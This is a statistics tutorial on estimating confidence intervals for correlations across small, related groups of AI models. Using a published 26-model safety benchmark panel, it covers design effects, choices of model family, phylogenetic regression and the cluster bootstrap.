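# Cluster bootstrap, permutation tests and hierarchical Bayesian models for correlations across small groups of AI models

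## Why do dozens of AI models carry less information than their number suggests?

Researchers often ask whether two properties of AI models go together, for example whether more capable models are also more truthful or more likely to refuse harmful requests. They score a few dozen models on both properties and compute a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two sets of scores move together. The textbook formulas for the uncertainty in that number treat each model as independent evidence. But AI models are rarely independent, because a company typically releases several sizes at once, trained on much the same data with the same methods, and other developers then build new models from them.

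Statisticians in medicine, education and economics have dealt with this problem for decades, since patients share clinics and pupils share teachers. Three of their methods suit AI models. The cluster bootstrap repeatedly redraws whole groups of related models at random to measure how much the correlation varies. Permutation tests compare the observed correlation with those obtained by shuffling the data in ways that preserve the group structure. Hierarchical Bayesian models represent the groups explicitly, giving each developer or base model its own deviation from the general pattern. Before choosing a method, it helps to know how large the problem is, and a little arithmetic gives a rough estimate for any given set of models.

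### A panel of 26 chat models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular AI safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Their main panel has 26 chat models. Each began as a base model, which a developer had pretrained on a large body of text, and was then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones have long since overtaken them, but the panel is still a good worked example because the paper prints every model's capability score.

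That score condenses 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one number per model. Ren and colleagues put the results in a table with a row for each of the 26 models and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores would not count for more. They then computed the first principal component, which is the set of 12 weights, scaled to unit length, that makes the weighted sum of a model's results vary as much as possible across the panel. This weighted sum is the capability score. It accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so a model that is good at one of these benchmarks tends to be good at most of the others. Scores run from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. Zero is the panel's average, so a score has meaning only relative to these 26 models.

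The next step is to correlate the capability score with each safety benchmark. The most familiar measure is Pearson's correlation,

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

where $x_i$ is model $i$'s capability score, $y_i$ its safety score, and the bars denote averages. It is large when models above average on one measure are also above average on the other, and it reaches 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, their Spearman correlation is 0.8. Ranks have an advantage here that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives as its reason for using them too: benchmark scores flatten out as models approach the ceiling, so the relation between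 two benchmarks is usually a curve, and ranks do not care how the curve bends as long as it keeps rising.

Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers are graded by a language model, had a correlation of 0.787 with capability. A model's rank on MT-Bench typically differed from its capability rank by about five places out of 26, while two unrelated rankings of 26 models would typically differ by between ten and eleven. HarmBench is a collection of 410 harmful behaviours that testers try to elicit. When testers asked for these behaviours directly, without any trick, the models' refusal rate had a correlation of −0.182 with capability, and the two ranks typically differed by eleven or twelve places.

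Ren and colleagues call a correlation "low" when it falls below 40%. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%, and that the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Epoch AI has since found a similar median correlation, 0.73, across 17 benchmarks, and warns that such figures depend on which models are compared. A set that ranges from very old models to very new ones will produce high correlations between almost any two tests.

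### What an ordinary confidence interval assumes

A different selection of 26 models would have given a somewhat different correlation. Researchers usually express this sampling uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The paper gives no interval for any of its capability correlations, but readers can calculate one with a method developed by the statistician Ronald Fisher if the models are independent of one another.

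Correlations are awkward to put an interval around directly, because they cannot go past 1 and so bunch up near it. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale:

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

On this scale, the estimate's standard error (its standard deviation from sample to sample) is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models, whatever the true correlation is. With 26 models the standard error is 0.209, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or 0.409, on either side of the estimate. For MT-Bench, $z$ is 1.064 and the interval runs from 0.655 to 1.472, which converts back to correlations of 0.58 to 0.90. For the HarmBench direct requests, the interval for the correlation is −0.53 to 0.22, so we can't even tell from these data whether more capable models in the panel's wider population refuse less or more. Fisher derived his formula for Pearson's correlation with normally distributed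 scores. For Spearman's correlation it gives slightly too narrow an interval, and a common adjustment would lower the bottom of the MT-Bench interval from 0.58 to 0.53.

The 40% cutoff looks less sharp with these intervals. An observed correlation of exactly 0.40 has an interval from 0.02 to 0.68, and a benchmark's interval lies wholly on one side of the cutoff only if its observed correlation is above about 0.68 or below about 0.02. MT-Bench meets this condition, but IFEval (instruction following, 57.8%), AdvGLUE++ (questions reworded to mislead models, 45.8%) and Discrim-Eval (discrimination in hypothetical decisions, 33.2%) do not. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks track general capability. I don't think that is badly wrong, but several benchmarks could change sides in a fresh sample of models. All the calculations so far also assume that the 26 models are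 independent pieces of evidence.

### Eight developers

The 26 models come from eight developers. Grouping by developer is one choice among several, and a different one would change the numbers below.

| Developer (models) | Number | Mean capability score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen-1.5) | 8 | −1.80 | −7.56 to 2.46 |
| Meta (Llama-2, Llama-3) | 5 | 0.85 | −1.86 to 4.58 |
| Mistral (Mistral, Mixtral) | 3 | 2.97 | 0.72 to 4.85 |
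| TII, Abu Dhabi (Falcon) | 3 | −0.19 | −3.69 to 2.59 |
| Google (Gemma-1.1) | 2 | −2.61 | −4.07 to −1.15 |
| 01.AI (Yi) | 2 | 0.53 | −0.67 to 1.73 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1.16 | −0.62 to 2.94 |
| Databricks (DBRX) | 1 | 3.59 | 3.59 |

Statisticians call such a group a cluster when its members may depend on one another in any way but different groups are independent. The natural candidate is a model family, a group of models expected to resemble each other because they share a developer, base model or training recipe. The number of clusters is written G, so here G = 8. In *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, MacKinnon (2026) warns that if clusters are correlated with each other, none of the methods he reviews is valid, even with unlimited data.

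*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that models from one developer resemble each other. The paper measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. With accuracy and other features held constant, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, a shared company added only 2.2 points.

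Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models make the same mistakes even when their developers and architectures differ. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between the two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of different models correlated at 0.59 on rough numerical estimation problems, and that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

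These studies measure shared mistakes on individual questions, which is a related but different problem from correlating scores across models. A badly worded question that all 26 models get wrong lowers every score by the same amount, which doesn't change the correlation. The models carry less information than their number suggests when some of them depart from the general pattern together, as when all of one developer's models refuse more often than their capability would suggest. The company effect in Kim and colleagues' data makes such shared departures plausible, but doesn't show how large they are on any particular safety benchmark.

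### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, puts a number on resemblance within clusters. Split the variance of a score into a part $b$ between clusters and a part $w$ within them. Then, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it for patients in clinics,

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{b}{b+w}.$$

When the ICC is 0, two models from the same developer are no more alike than two from different developers, and when it is 1, they are identical, so the second adds no information. In the simplest statistical model behind the formula, each developer has a random shift that all its AI models share, and each AI model also has its own independent shift. The correlation between any two AI models from the same developer then equals the ICC.

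The effect on an average follows in a few lines. Let each of $n$ models have a score with variance $\sigma^2$, let $\rho$ be the ICC, and let $N_g$ be the number of models from developer $g$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. The $n$ variances contribute $n\sigma^2$. Developer $g$ has $N_g(N_g-1)$ ordered pairs of different models, each with covariance $\rho\sigma^2$, and pairs from different developers contribute nothing. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

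$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+\left(\frac{\sum_g N_g^2}{n}-1\right)\rho\right].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the true variance to the $\sigma^2/n$ that independent models would give. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent models that would be equally informative. In this panel, the squared group sizes are 64, 25, 9, 9, 4, 4, 4 and 1, for a total of 120. Since 120/26 − 1 is 3.615, the design effect is 1 + 3.615 × ICC. With an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 2.81, and the 26 models carry about as much information as nine independent models.

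Unequal group sizes make the loss of information worse. If the eight developers had 3.25 models each, the multiplier would be 2.25 instead of 3.615. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* expresses the same penalty using the coefficient of variation of the cluster sizes (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which also gives 3.615 here. Alibaba accounts for 28 of the table's 47 pairs of models with a common developer. In the extreme case of an ICC of 1, each developer's models are in effect copies of one model. The effective number is then 5.6, fewer than the eight developers, because a plain average counts Alibaba's one distinct result eight times.

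People have also applied this arithmetic to several AI models answering the same question. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on whether software packages used cryptography. The number of yes votes per package varied about 3.1 times as much as it would have if the models had voted independently, so the five votes carried as much information as roughly 1.6 independent votes. In the estimation study, where the error correlation was 0.59, one answer from each of 30 different models would be worth about 1.65 independent answers.

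### Why a correlation suffers less than an average

A correlation across the 26 related models in this panel can still be informative, because the design effect above applies to a mean, and a correlation behaves like a slope. If we rescale both variables to have variance 1 and fit a straight line, the line's slope is Pearson's correlation. Doing the same with ranks gives Spearman's. The relevant quantity for a slope is the residual, the part of a model's safety score that the line does not predict from its capability.

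Suppose Alibaba's training makes all eight of its chat models safer by the same amount than their capability predicts. Its weak models then sit too high at the left end of the graph, which tilts the line down, and its strong models sit too high at the right end, which tilts it up. Much of the shared error cancels. It would not cancel if all eight had similar capability, since they would all pull the same way. So the harm depends on two resemblances at once, in the predictor and in the residual. The economist Brent Moulton worked out the resulting factor in 1986. In the version that Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give for clusters of unequal size, and with this panel's sizes, it is approximately

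$$1+3.615\times\rho_x\times\rho_u,$$

where $\rho_x$ is the ICC of the predictor and $\rho_u$ the ICC of the residuals. If either is zero, clustering does no harm to the slope.

The capability scores in the paper are enough to compute $\rho_x$. The standard method compares how much developers' averages differ with how much models from the same developer differ. The squared distance of each developer's average from the overall average, multiplied by that developer's number of models, adds up to 85.8 across developers, and dividing by G − 1 = 7 gives 12.26. The squared distances of models from their own developer's average add up to 144.0, and dividing by 26 − 8 = 18 gives 8.00, which estimates $w$. If developers did not differ, the two figures would be equal on average, so the excess of 4.26, divided by a typical cluster size of 3.05, estimates $b$ at 1.40. The ICC is then 1.40/(1.40 + 8.00),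 or about 0.15.

The predictor's intraclass correlation (ICC) is low because developers release models in many sizes. Qwen-1.5 models alone rank from last to seventh in the panel. Even a residual ICC of 0.5 therefore raises the variance of the slope by only about 27%.

| ICC of the scores or residuals | Variance of a mean, multiplied by | Effective models for a mean | Variance of the capability slope, multiplied by |
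|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 26 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 1.54 | 17 | 1.08 |
| 0.30 | 2.08 | 12 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 2.81 | 9 | 1.27 |
| 1.00 | 4.62 | 6 | 1.54 |

Moulton's factor is an approximation, but summing the actual products of capability scores within each developer gives nearly the same value, 1.26 instead of 1.27. Ranks, which suit a Spearman correlation better, have an ICC of 0.18 and an inflation factor between 1.2 and 1.3. Applying a factor of 1.27 to Fisher's interval widens the MT-Bench range from 0.58–0.90 to about 0.54–0.91. For an observed correlation of 0.40, the interval would widen from 0.02–0.68 to roughly −0.04 to 0.71. The change is modest, but the correlation would lose its nominal significance.

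The residual ICC is the uncertain input. Estimating it requires every model's score on the safety benchmark, and even with those scores, eight developers are too few for a precise estimate. The capability ICC, for example, is estimated at 0.15, but a conventional 95% interval for it as a property of developers in general runs from 0 to about 0.65.

### Where the reassurance fails

Some predictors do not vary within a developer. A researcher might ask whether models from companies with a published safety policy refuse more harmful requests, or whether models from different countries differ in political bias. All eight Qwen models then share one value of the predictor, so $\rho_x$ is 1 and the slope has the full design effect of a mean, which is 2.81 for a residual ICC of 0.5. When clusters are large, even a tiny ICC can greatly inflate the variance. Cameron and Miller cite Moulton's example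 of 18,946 American workers in 49 states, where the predictors were characteristics of the state. The residual ICC was only 0.032, but with 387 workers per state the variance was 13.3 times what the default formula gave, and the correct standard errors were 3.7 times as large. Panels of AI models can come close to this case even when the predictor is not a company-level one. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one base model will have nearly the same capability score, and so will a developer's successive minor releases.

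Slopes that differ between developers cause a separate problem. Moulton's factor assumes that whatever a developer's models share shifts them all equally. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, consider this almost certainly too simple, since a good teacher, for example, helps some pupils more than others. Similarly, one company's safety training might work better in its large models than in its small ones, while another's does the reverse. Each developer then has its own line relating safety to capability, some steeper than the common line and some flatter. When a developer's line is steeper, its strong models lie above the common line and its weak models below it, and both errors tilt the estimated common line upwards. The errors no longer cancel as they do when the shift is equal, even if the developer's models range widely in size.

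The common slope in that situation is a weighted average of the developers' slopes, where each developer's weight is its share of the total squared capability scores, so models far from the average count most. Alibaba has 45% of the weight, and the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, supplies 25% by itself. With weights this uneven, differences between developers average out about as well as they would in an equal-weighted average of 3.9 developers. Using ranks reduces the influence of extreme scores, which cuts Alibaba's share to 32% and raises the equivalent number of developers to 5.4.

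Suppose both variables have variance 1 and their true correlation is 0.40. If the models were independent, the slope's standard error would be about 0.19. If developers' slopes vary around the common slope with a standard deviation of 0.3, that adds a component of 0.15. The squares of the two components add, so the standard error rises to about 0.24. Testing more sizes of Qwen would reduce the 0.19 a little, but it could even increase the 0.15 by giving Alibaba even more weight. Only adding more developers reliably reduces the second component.

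## What should count as a family, and which correlation is being estimated?

Grouping the 26 models in the panel by developer gives eight clusters, but other groupings are about as easy to defend. Two models may resemble each other because they share a base model, because they belong to the same generation, or because their developers used the same recipe after pretraining. One may also have been distilled from the other, meaning that its developer trained it to imitate a large set of the other model's answers, and the two models can come from different companies. Every method for clustered data takes the grouping as an input, so a wrong grouping produces a wrong standard error without any warning.

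### One panel, several groupings

These methods let two models depend on each other only if they share a group, so a simple way to compare groupings is to count how many of the panel's 325 pairs of models each grouping puts in the same group.

| Grouping | G | Largest group | Linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chat model's own base model | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Developer, with Llama 2 and Llama 3 separate | 9 | 8 | 41 |
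| Developer | 8 | 8 | 47 |
| Developer's home country | 4 | 12 | 100 |

A shared base model is the most obvious way for two models to be related, but no two chat models in this panel share one. Even the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models came from separate pretraining runs. Grouping by base model, as in the top row, is therefore the same as ignoring families here. On a leaderboard with many amateur fine-tunes, the same rule would put many models from different developers into one Llama group.

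Meta is the only developer with two generations in the panel. Separating Llama 2 from Llama 3 raises G from 8 to 9 and amounts to assuming that none of Meta's habits carried over. The split hardly changes the variance of the capability slope. With a residual intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, the variance is 1.29 times what independent models would give, compared with 1.27 before. The multiplier in the design effect falls from 3.615 to 3.154, but the ICC of the capability scores rises from 0.15 to 0.18, because the Llama 3 models score well above Llama 2 models of similar size. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports a similar check on a rank correlation across model families. The correlation was 0.893 with seven families and 0.883 with nine, when Qwen was split into three generations. Leaving out a whole family made more difference, lowering the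 correlation to 0.829 in the worst case.

A shared base model does not guarantee that two models closely resemble each other. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how far a company can inflate its leaderboard rank by testing many private variants and submitting the best, which depends on how alike the variants are. In one dataset, the right and wrong answers of base models and their own instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.44 to 0.65 across questions, which overlaps with the range of 0.33 to 0.50 for models from different providers.

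The correlation between siblings also depends on how they were trained after the base model. Yang and Chen made 20 variants of each of three base models by fine-tuning them on example answers, with different data mixtures and settings. They made ten more from one of the same bases with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They then estimated how strongly two siblings' average benchmark scores would correlate across new draws of the questions. The typical correlation was 0.81 for the preference-trained siblings, but only 0.42 to 0.58 for siblings fine-tuned on examples, including some smaller sets. Preference training had moved the models very little from their common starting point. Like the results of Kim and colleagues, these figures concern answers to individual questions, so they can't show how far siblings depart together from the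 trend relating safety to capability.

### When groupings cross

Two groupings are nested when every smaller group lies wholly inside one larger group, as Llama 2 and Llama 3 both lie inside Meta. They are crossed when a group in one overlaps several groups in the other. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released six models distilled from its reasoning model R1. It made them by further training four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1.

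DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B share a teacher, and each also shares a base model with an official chat model, from Meta and Alibaba respectively. Grouping the four models by developer misses the shared bases, while grouping them by base model misses the shared teacher. If the researcher requires clusters that share nothing with one another, these links put all four models in a single cluster. A few distilled models can join most of a panel together in this way.

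Two-way clustering avoids that merger. As MacKinnon and colleagues describe it, the researcher computes the variance of the estimate three times and combines the results:

$$V = V_{\text{developer}} + V_{\text{base}} - V_{\text{developer and base}}.$$

The last term groups models that share both a developer and a base, and subtracting it prevents those pairs from counting twice. The method assumes independence only between models that share neither. Its theory is less settled than that of ordinary clustering, and the subtraction can make the estimated variance negative. Hierarchical models can instead include separate random effects for developers and for base models.

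Neither approach helps with links that nobody has disclosed. Developers rarely list their training data, and a company that has trained on a competitor's answers has little reason to say so.

### Economists' advice on choosing a level

Economists face the same choice when they decide whether to cluster pupils by classroom, school or district. Clustering too finely ignores real covariances between the small groups. MacKinnon and colleagues report that tests then reject true null hypotheses far too often, and that extra data from the same groups makes the problem worse. Adding ten more Qwen models to a study that treated each one as independent would have this effect. Clustering too coarsely means estimating many covariances that are really zero, which makes confidence intervals wider than necessary. If there are few clusters, the estimates are also poor, which produces some false positives.

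Cameron and Miller suggest clustering at the coarsest feasible level. MacKinnon and colleagues consider this dangerous when there are few clusters or their sizes are very uneven, and a typical panel of AI models has both problems. Grouping the 26 models by country would leave four clusters, one with twelve models. An alternative is to compute the standard error at each plausible level and report the largest. This is more cautious because standard errors from a handful of clusters tend to be too small, and when they are, this rule selects a finer grouping. However, it misses more real effects.

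When the predictor is a property of the company, such as a published safety policy, it makes no sense to group models more finely than by company.

Placebo regressions offer an empirical check. The researcher invents a meaningless predictor, for example by drawing one random number per developer and assigning it to all of that developer's models. They regress the real safety scores on it, test the slope at the 5% level, and repeat this thousands of times with new random numbers. A sound method should find a significant slope in about 5% of runs. If the residuals in the 26-model panel had an ICC of 0.5, Moulton's formula implies that a method treating the models as independent would find a significant slope in about 24% of runs. That figure is too high for a study of capability, because capability varies a great deal within developers. A placebo with the same ICC as the real capability scores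 would look significant in about 8% of runs, so the placebo should have an ICC similar to that of the predictor it replaces.

MacKinnon and colleagues warn against picking the level that passes such a check and then proceeding as if it had been fixed in advance, because the selection adds false positives. With eight developers, the rejection rate is also a noisy guide even after thousands of repetitions, because every run reuses the same eight sets of residuals.

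### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

A researcher who tries several groupings can easily, without meaning to, settle on the one that gives the most interesting correlation. Yang and Chen guarded against this by writing down mechanical rules before they computed any correlations. They started from 395 models on a public leaderboard. Models belonged to the same family if their identifiers shared an organisation prefix and an explicit series name, such as Chupacabra-7B followed by a version number, and a family needed at least three members. The rules produced 12 families of three to eight models, and Yang and Chen did not add or remove any families afterwards. As a broader check, they grouped models from a later version of the leaderboard by the base model each submitter had declared, which gave 45 families.

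Their 12 families contain only 47 models. That is fine for measuring how alike siblings are, but a correlation across a whole panel needs a rule that assigns every model to a family, including those without siblings. Mechanical rules also leave some decisions open. For the 26 chat models, these rules would separate Mistral-7B from the two Mixtral models, although one company made all three, and someone would still have to decide whether the series name is "Llama" or "Llama-2". Names can also fail to show which family a model belongs to. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which tested predictions on families left out of the fitting, notes that fine-tunes with uninformative names stayed in the training data and made the task look easier than it was.

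### Measuring relatedness from what models write

Researchers can infer which models are related from their behaviour instead of relying on names and documentation. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) does this with a method from population genetics, where two populations count as close if they carry the same gene variants at similar frequencies. It treats a model as a population, the opening of a text as a gene, and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene.

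The procedure starts with 128 openings, each cut off after 20 to 100 characters, from a collection of mathematical texts or a set of programming problems. Each model continues every opening 32 times. Only the first four characters of a continuation count, because models divide text into different units and would otherwise seem to disagree when they had written the same word. If $P_A(t\mid c)$ is the share of model A's continuations of opening $c$ that begin with $t$, the similarity of A and B is

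$$S(A,B)=\frac{\sum_c\sum_t P_A(t\mid c)\,P_B(t\mid c)}{\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_t P_A(t\mid c)^2\;\sum_c\sum_t P_B(t\mid c)^2}}.$$

The similarity between two models is 1 when they write the same continuations at the same rates, and 0 when they never write the same continuation. For example, suppose there is only one opening. If model A continues it one way 75% of the time and another way 25% of the time, and model B splits evenly between the same two continuations, their similarity is 0.89. A standard algorithm converts the similarities into distances and the distances into a family tree.

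Yax and colleagues tested the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had published their history. It recovered the true tree from the mathematical openings, but with the programming openings it got the branching right and misplaced the root. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia and some of the Falcon models, which come from three different organisations, were mixed together, probably because all had trained on versions of the same web archive. Grouping models by developer would miss that connection. Chat services are harder to place because they insert hidden text before the opening. *LLM DNA* (2025) also builds a tree from model behaviour, covering 305 models, and looks for undocumented links between them.

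Such measurements could replace hard groups altogether. Biologists have worked this way since 1985, when Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that species are not independent data points. Imagine 40 species in two ancient groups of 20, where one group is larger and longer-lived than the other. A plot of lifespan against body size shows a strong correlation across 40 points, yet evolution may have produced only one difference between two ancestors. Felsenstein's solution was to compare each species with its closest relative, then compare the estimated ancestors of those pairs, and so on down the tree, scaling each difference by the time available for it to arise. Phylogenetic regression generalises the idea. It estimates the intercept and slope together as

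$$\hat\beta=(X^\top V^{-1}X)^{-1}X^\top V^{-1}y,$$

where $y$ holds the outcomes, $X$ a column of ones and the predictor, and $V$ the covariances that relatedness leads us to expect, which are larger for species with a longer shared history. Hard groups are the special case in which $V$ has a single value $\rho$ for any two members of one family and zero for everyone else.

Linguists have done the same. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that giving each language family its own average level captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores the branches inside a family. For AI models, a matrix also allows R1-Distill-Llama-8B to be close to both its base and its teacher, whereas a tree allows it only one parent. $S$ is also a valid covariance matrix.

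But models can write similarly without being related. Yax and colleagues could predict models' benchmark scores from their similarities, even for families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.68. So $S$ partly reflects capability. If equally capable models look related, the regression will give less weight to comparisons between strong and weak models, which are the ones that show whether safety changes with capability. A researcher can reduce this problem by shrinking all the similarities by a common factor estimated from the data, though 26 models are too few to determine it precisely.

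### Three correlations in six models

How models are grouped into families also affects which correlation a study estimates. For example, three families of two models each might have these (capability, safety) scores: (1, 5) and (2, 6); (3, 3) and (4, 4); (5, 1) and (6, 2). Within each family, the model that scores one point higher on capability also scores one point higher on safety, but families with higher capability scores have lower safety scores.

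| Correlation | How to compute it | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All six models together | −0.83 | Is a more capable model likely to be safer, if its family is unknown? |
| Between families | The three family averages | −1 | Do families with more capable models have safer ones? |
| Within families | Each model minus its family's average | +1 | Is the more capable of two siblings safer? |

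All three values are correct. Someone choosing between unfamiliar models would want the pooled one, while a developer planning a larger version of its current model would want the within-family one, assuming nothing else changes with size.

The pooled slope is an average of the between-family and within-family slopes, weighted by each level's share of the variation in capability. The squared distances of the six capability values from their mean of 3.5 add up to 17.5. Differences between family averages account for 16 of this, and differences between siblings account for 1.5. The pooled slope is therefore (16 × −1 + 1.5 × 1)/17.5, or −0.83, which equals the correlation because both variables have the same spread.

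A regression that accounts for relatedness can change the estimated slope as well as its margin of error. In the formula with $V$, setting $\rho$ to 0 gives the pooled slope of −0.83. The slope is −0.56 with $\rho$ = 0.5 and +0.28 with $\rho$ = 0.9. It changes because differences between siblings become more informative the more closely related the siblings are assumed to be. If one true slope applied both within and between families, all these versions would estimate the same slope and differ only by chance. If the two slopes differ, a researcher who adopts a more sophisticated method may estimate a different quantity without noticing.

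In the 26-model panel, about 40% of the variation in capability ranks is between developers and 60% is within them. The pooled correlation of −0.18 between capability and refusal of HarmBench's direct requests could therefore reflect no relation within developers and a slope of −0.46 between them. It could also reflect a slope of +0.2 within developers, with larger models from the same developer refusing more, and a slope of −0.77 between developers. The published correlation is consistent with both cases. Even with the full data, the between-developer slope would be hard to estimate precisely because it depends on eight averages. By Fisher's formula, an observed correlation of 0.6 across eight independent points has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.92.

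One member of the team that built the panel has said that the method makes most sense when all the models come from one class, made with the same mix of training techniques, or even from one family. Ren and colleagues partly did this by analysing base models and chat models separately, and MT-Bench's correlation with capability was 0.642 among base models and 0.787 among chat models. Within each set, however, they deliberately mixed developers and architectures to avoid skewing the results towards any one of them. A correlation within Qwen-1.5 alone is easy to interpret, but it rests on eight models from one developer and can't show whether other developers' models follow the same pattern.

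### A sample of models, or all of them?

Researchers also disagree about whether a panel of models is a sample of anything. MacKinnon and colleagues adopt a model-based view, in which the data are one outcome of a random process that could have turned out differently, and the aim is to learn about that process. They contrast this with a design-based view, in which uncertainty arises because the researcher observed only part of a fixed population.

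On the design-based view, someone who has tested every model they care about has no sampling error. The correlation between MT-Bench and capability in the panel is 0.787, apart from the noise of using these 80 questions rather than a different 80. Testing only part of the population still reduces sampling error. If eight developers were a random sample from a population of ten, the variance of an average across developers would be a fifth of what the usual formula gives.

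This view suits a buyer comparing products now on sale, but it fits badly with the claims that researchers usually make. Ren and colleagues, for example, recommend that safety research concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve, and this advice concerns models that did not exist when they wrote. The relevant uncertainty then includes which developers will matter and how they will train their models. Nobody drew the eight developers at random from future ones, so a confidence interval has no literal meaning for future developers. This is a reason for more caution than the interval implies, but an interval that treats developers as the sampled units at least shows how much the result would vary among developers like these.

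Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to treat comparisons between models as descriptions of the models tested and not to generalise beyond them. Lin's clusters are single models that each give many answers, so the natural counterpart for a correlation across models is the number of independent families. Lin also suggests generalising over questions instead, if they come from a well-defined pool. A study of three families could then show that the correlation among the models tested would hold for a new set of questions, but not that it would hold for a fourth family.

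## How does resampling whole families work, and where does it break?

The standard error of a correlation describes how much the correlation would vary from one sample of models to another, but a researcher has only one sample. The bootstrap, invented by Brad Efron, uses that sample as a stand-in for the population. In its ordinary form, a computer draws 26 models at random from the panel's 26, with replacement, so some models appear several times and others not at all. It computes the correlation in this resample and repeats the process thousands of times. The standard deviation of these correlations estimates the standard error.

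The ordinary bootstrap draws each model separately, which treats the models as independent. A resample usually contains between five and eleven of Alibaba's models, counting repeats, and only about one in 14,000 contains none of the eight. But if Alibaba's models share a quirk, the main uncertainty is what the result would have been with a different set of developers, perhaps without Alibaba, and the ordinary bootstrap almost never simulates that.

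### The cluster bootstrap, step by step

The cluster bootstrap draws developers instead of models. It works for almost any statistic:

1. Assign every model to one family, using a rule fixed in advance, and compute the correlation $r$ in the full panel.
2. Draw G families at random with replacement, so that each family has probability 1/G on every draw.
3. Put all the models of each drawn family into the resample. If a family comes up twice, include its models twice, and give the two copies different family labels.
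4. Recompute everything that depends on the data, including the capability score, the ranks and the correlation, which is now $r^*$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 10,000 times and store every $r^*$.
6. Use the spread of the stored values to calculate a standard error or a confidence interval.

The new labels in step 3 matter whenever a later calculation uses the families, such as a clustered standard error within each resample. Without them, the software would merge two copies of Alibaba into one family of 16 models. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also relabels repeated draws when it resamples 20 test items together with all the models' answers to them.

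To compare two correlations, such as that between MT-Bench and capability and that between HarmBench and capability, researchers should compute both in every resample and put the interval around their difference. Separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, because both correlations depend on which developers are drawn and so rise and fall together. *Beyond Detection* (2026) resamples 20 families of social-engineering scenarios, each with all its variants, and likewise uses the same draws for every comparison between models.

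Resampling groups usually widens the interval. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 sets of six, and the comparisons within each set share background literature. Resampling whole sets made the intervals for four models 11–27% wider than resampling single comparisons did.

### Refitting the capability score

Step 4 is easy to get wrong when one of the variables is an estimate. The weights in the capability score come from the same 26 models as the correlation, and a different set of developers would give different weights. So the researcher has to repeat the whole calculation in each resample, including the weights and the rescaling, starting from a table of benchmark results with a row for every drawn model.

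Principal components have an arbitrary sign. The weights are chosen to make the scores vary as much as possible, and reversing every sign doesn't change how much they vary, so software may return either version. In a resample with reversed weights, the strongest model gets the lowest score and a correlation of 0.79 becomes −0.79. If this happened in half the resamples, the interval would run from strongly negative to strongly positive only because of the arbitrary signs. A simple remedy, from *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p > 1 million* (Fisher, Caffo and colleagues, 2014), is to multiply each new weight by the corresponding original weight, add up the products, and reverse all the new signs if the total is negative.

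If two directions explain similar amounts of variation, a resample can also change which one counts as the first component. Some statisticians rotate the new components to match the original ones. Fisher and colleagues argue against this, because the same changes would also occur in real new samples. They advise computing the interval for the final output of the analysis, which here is the correlation.

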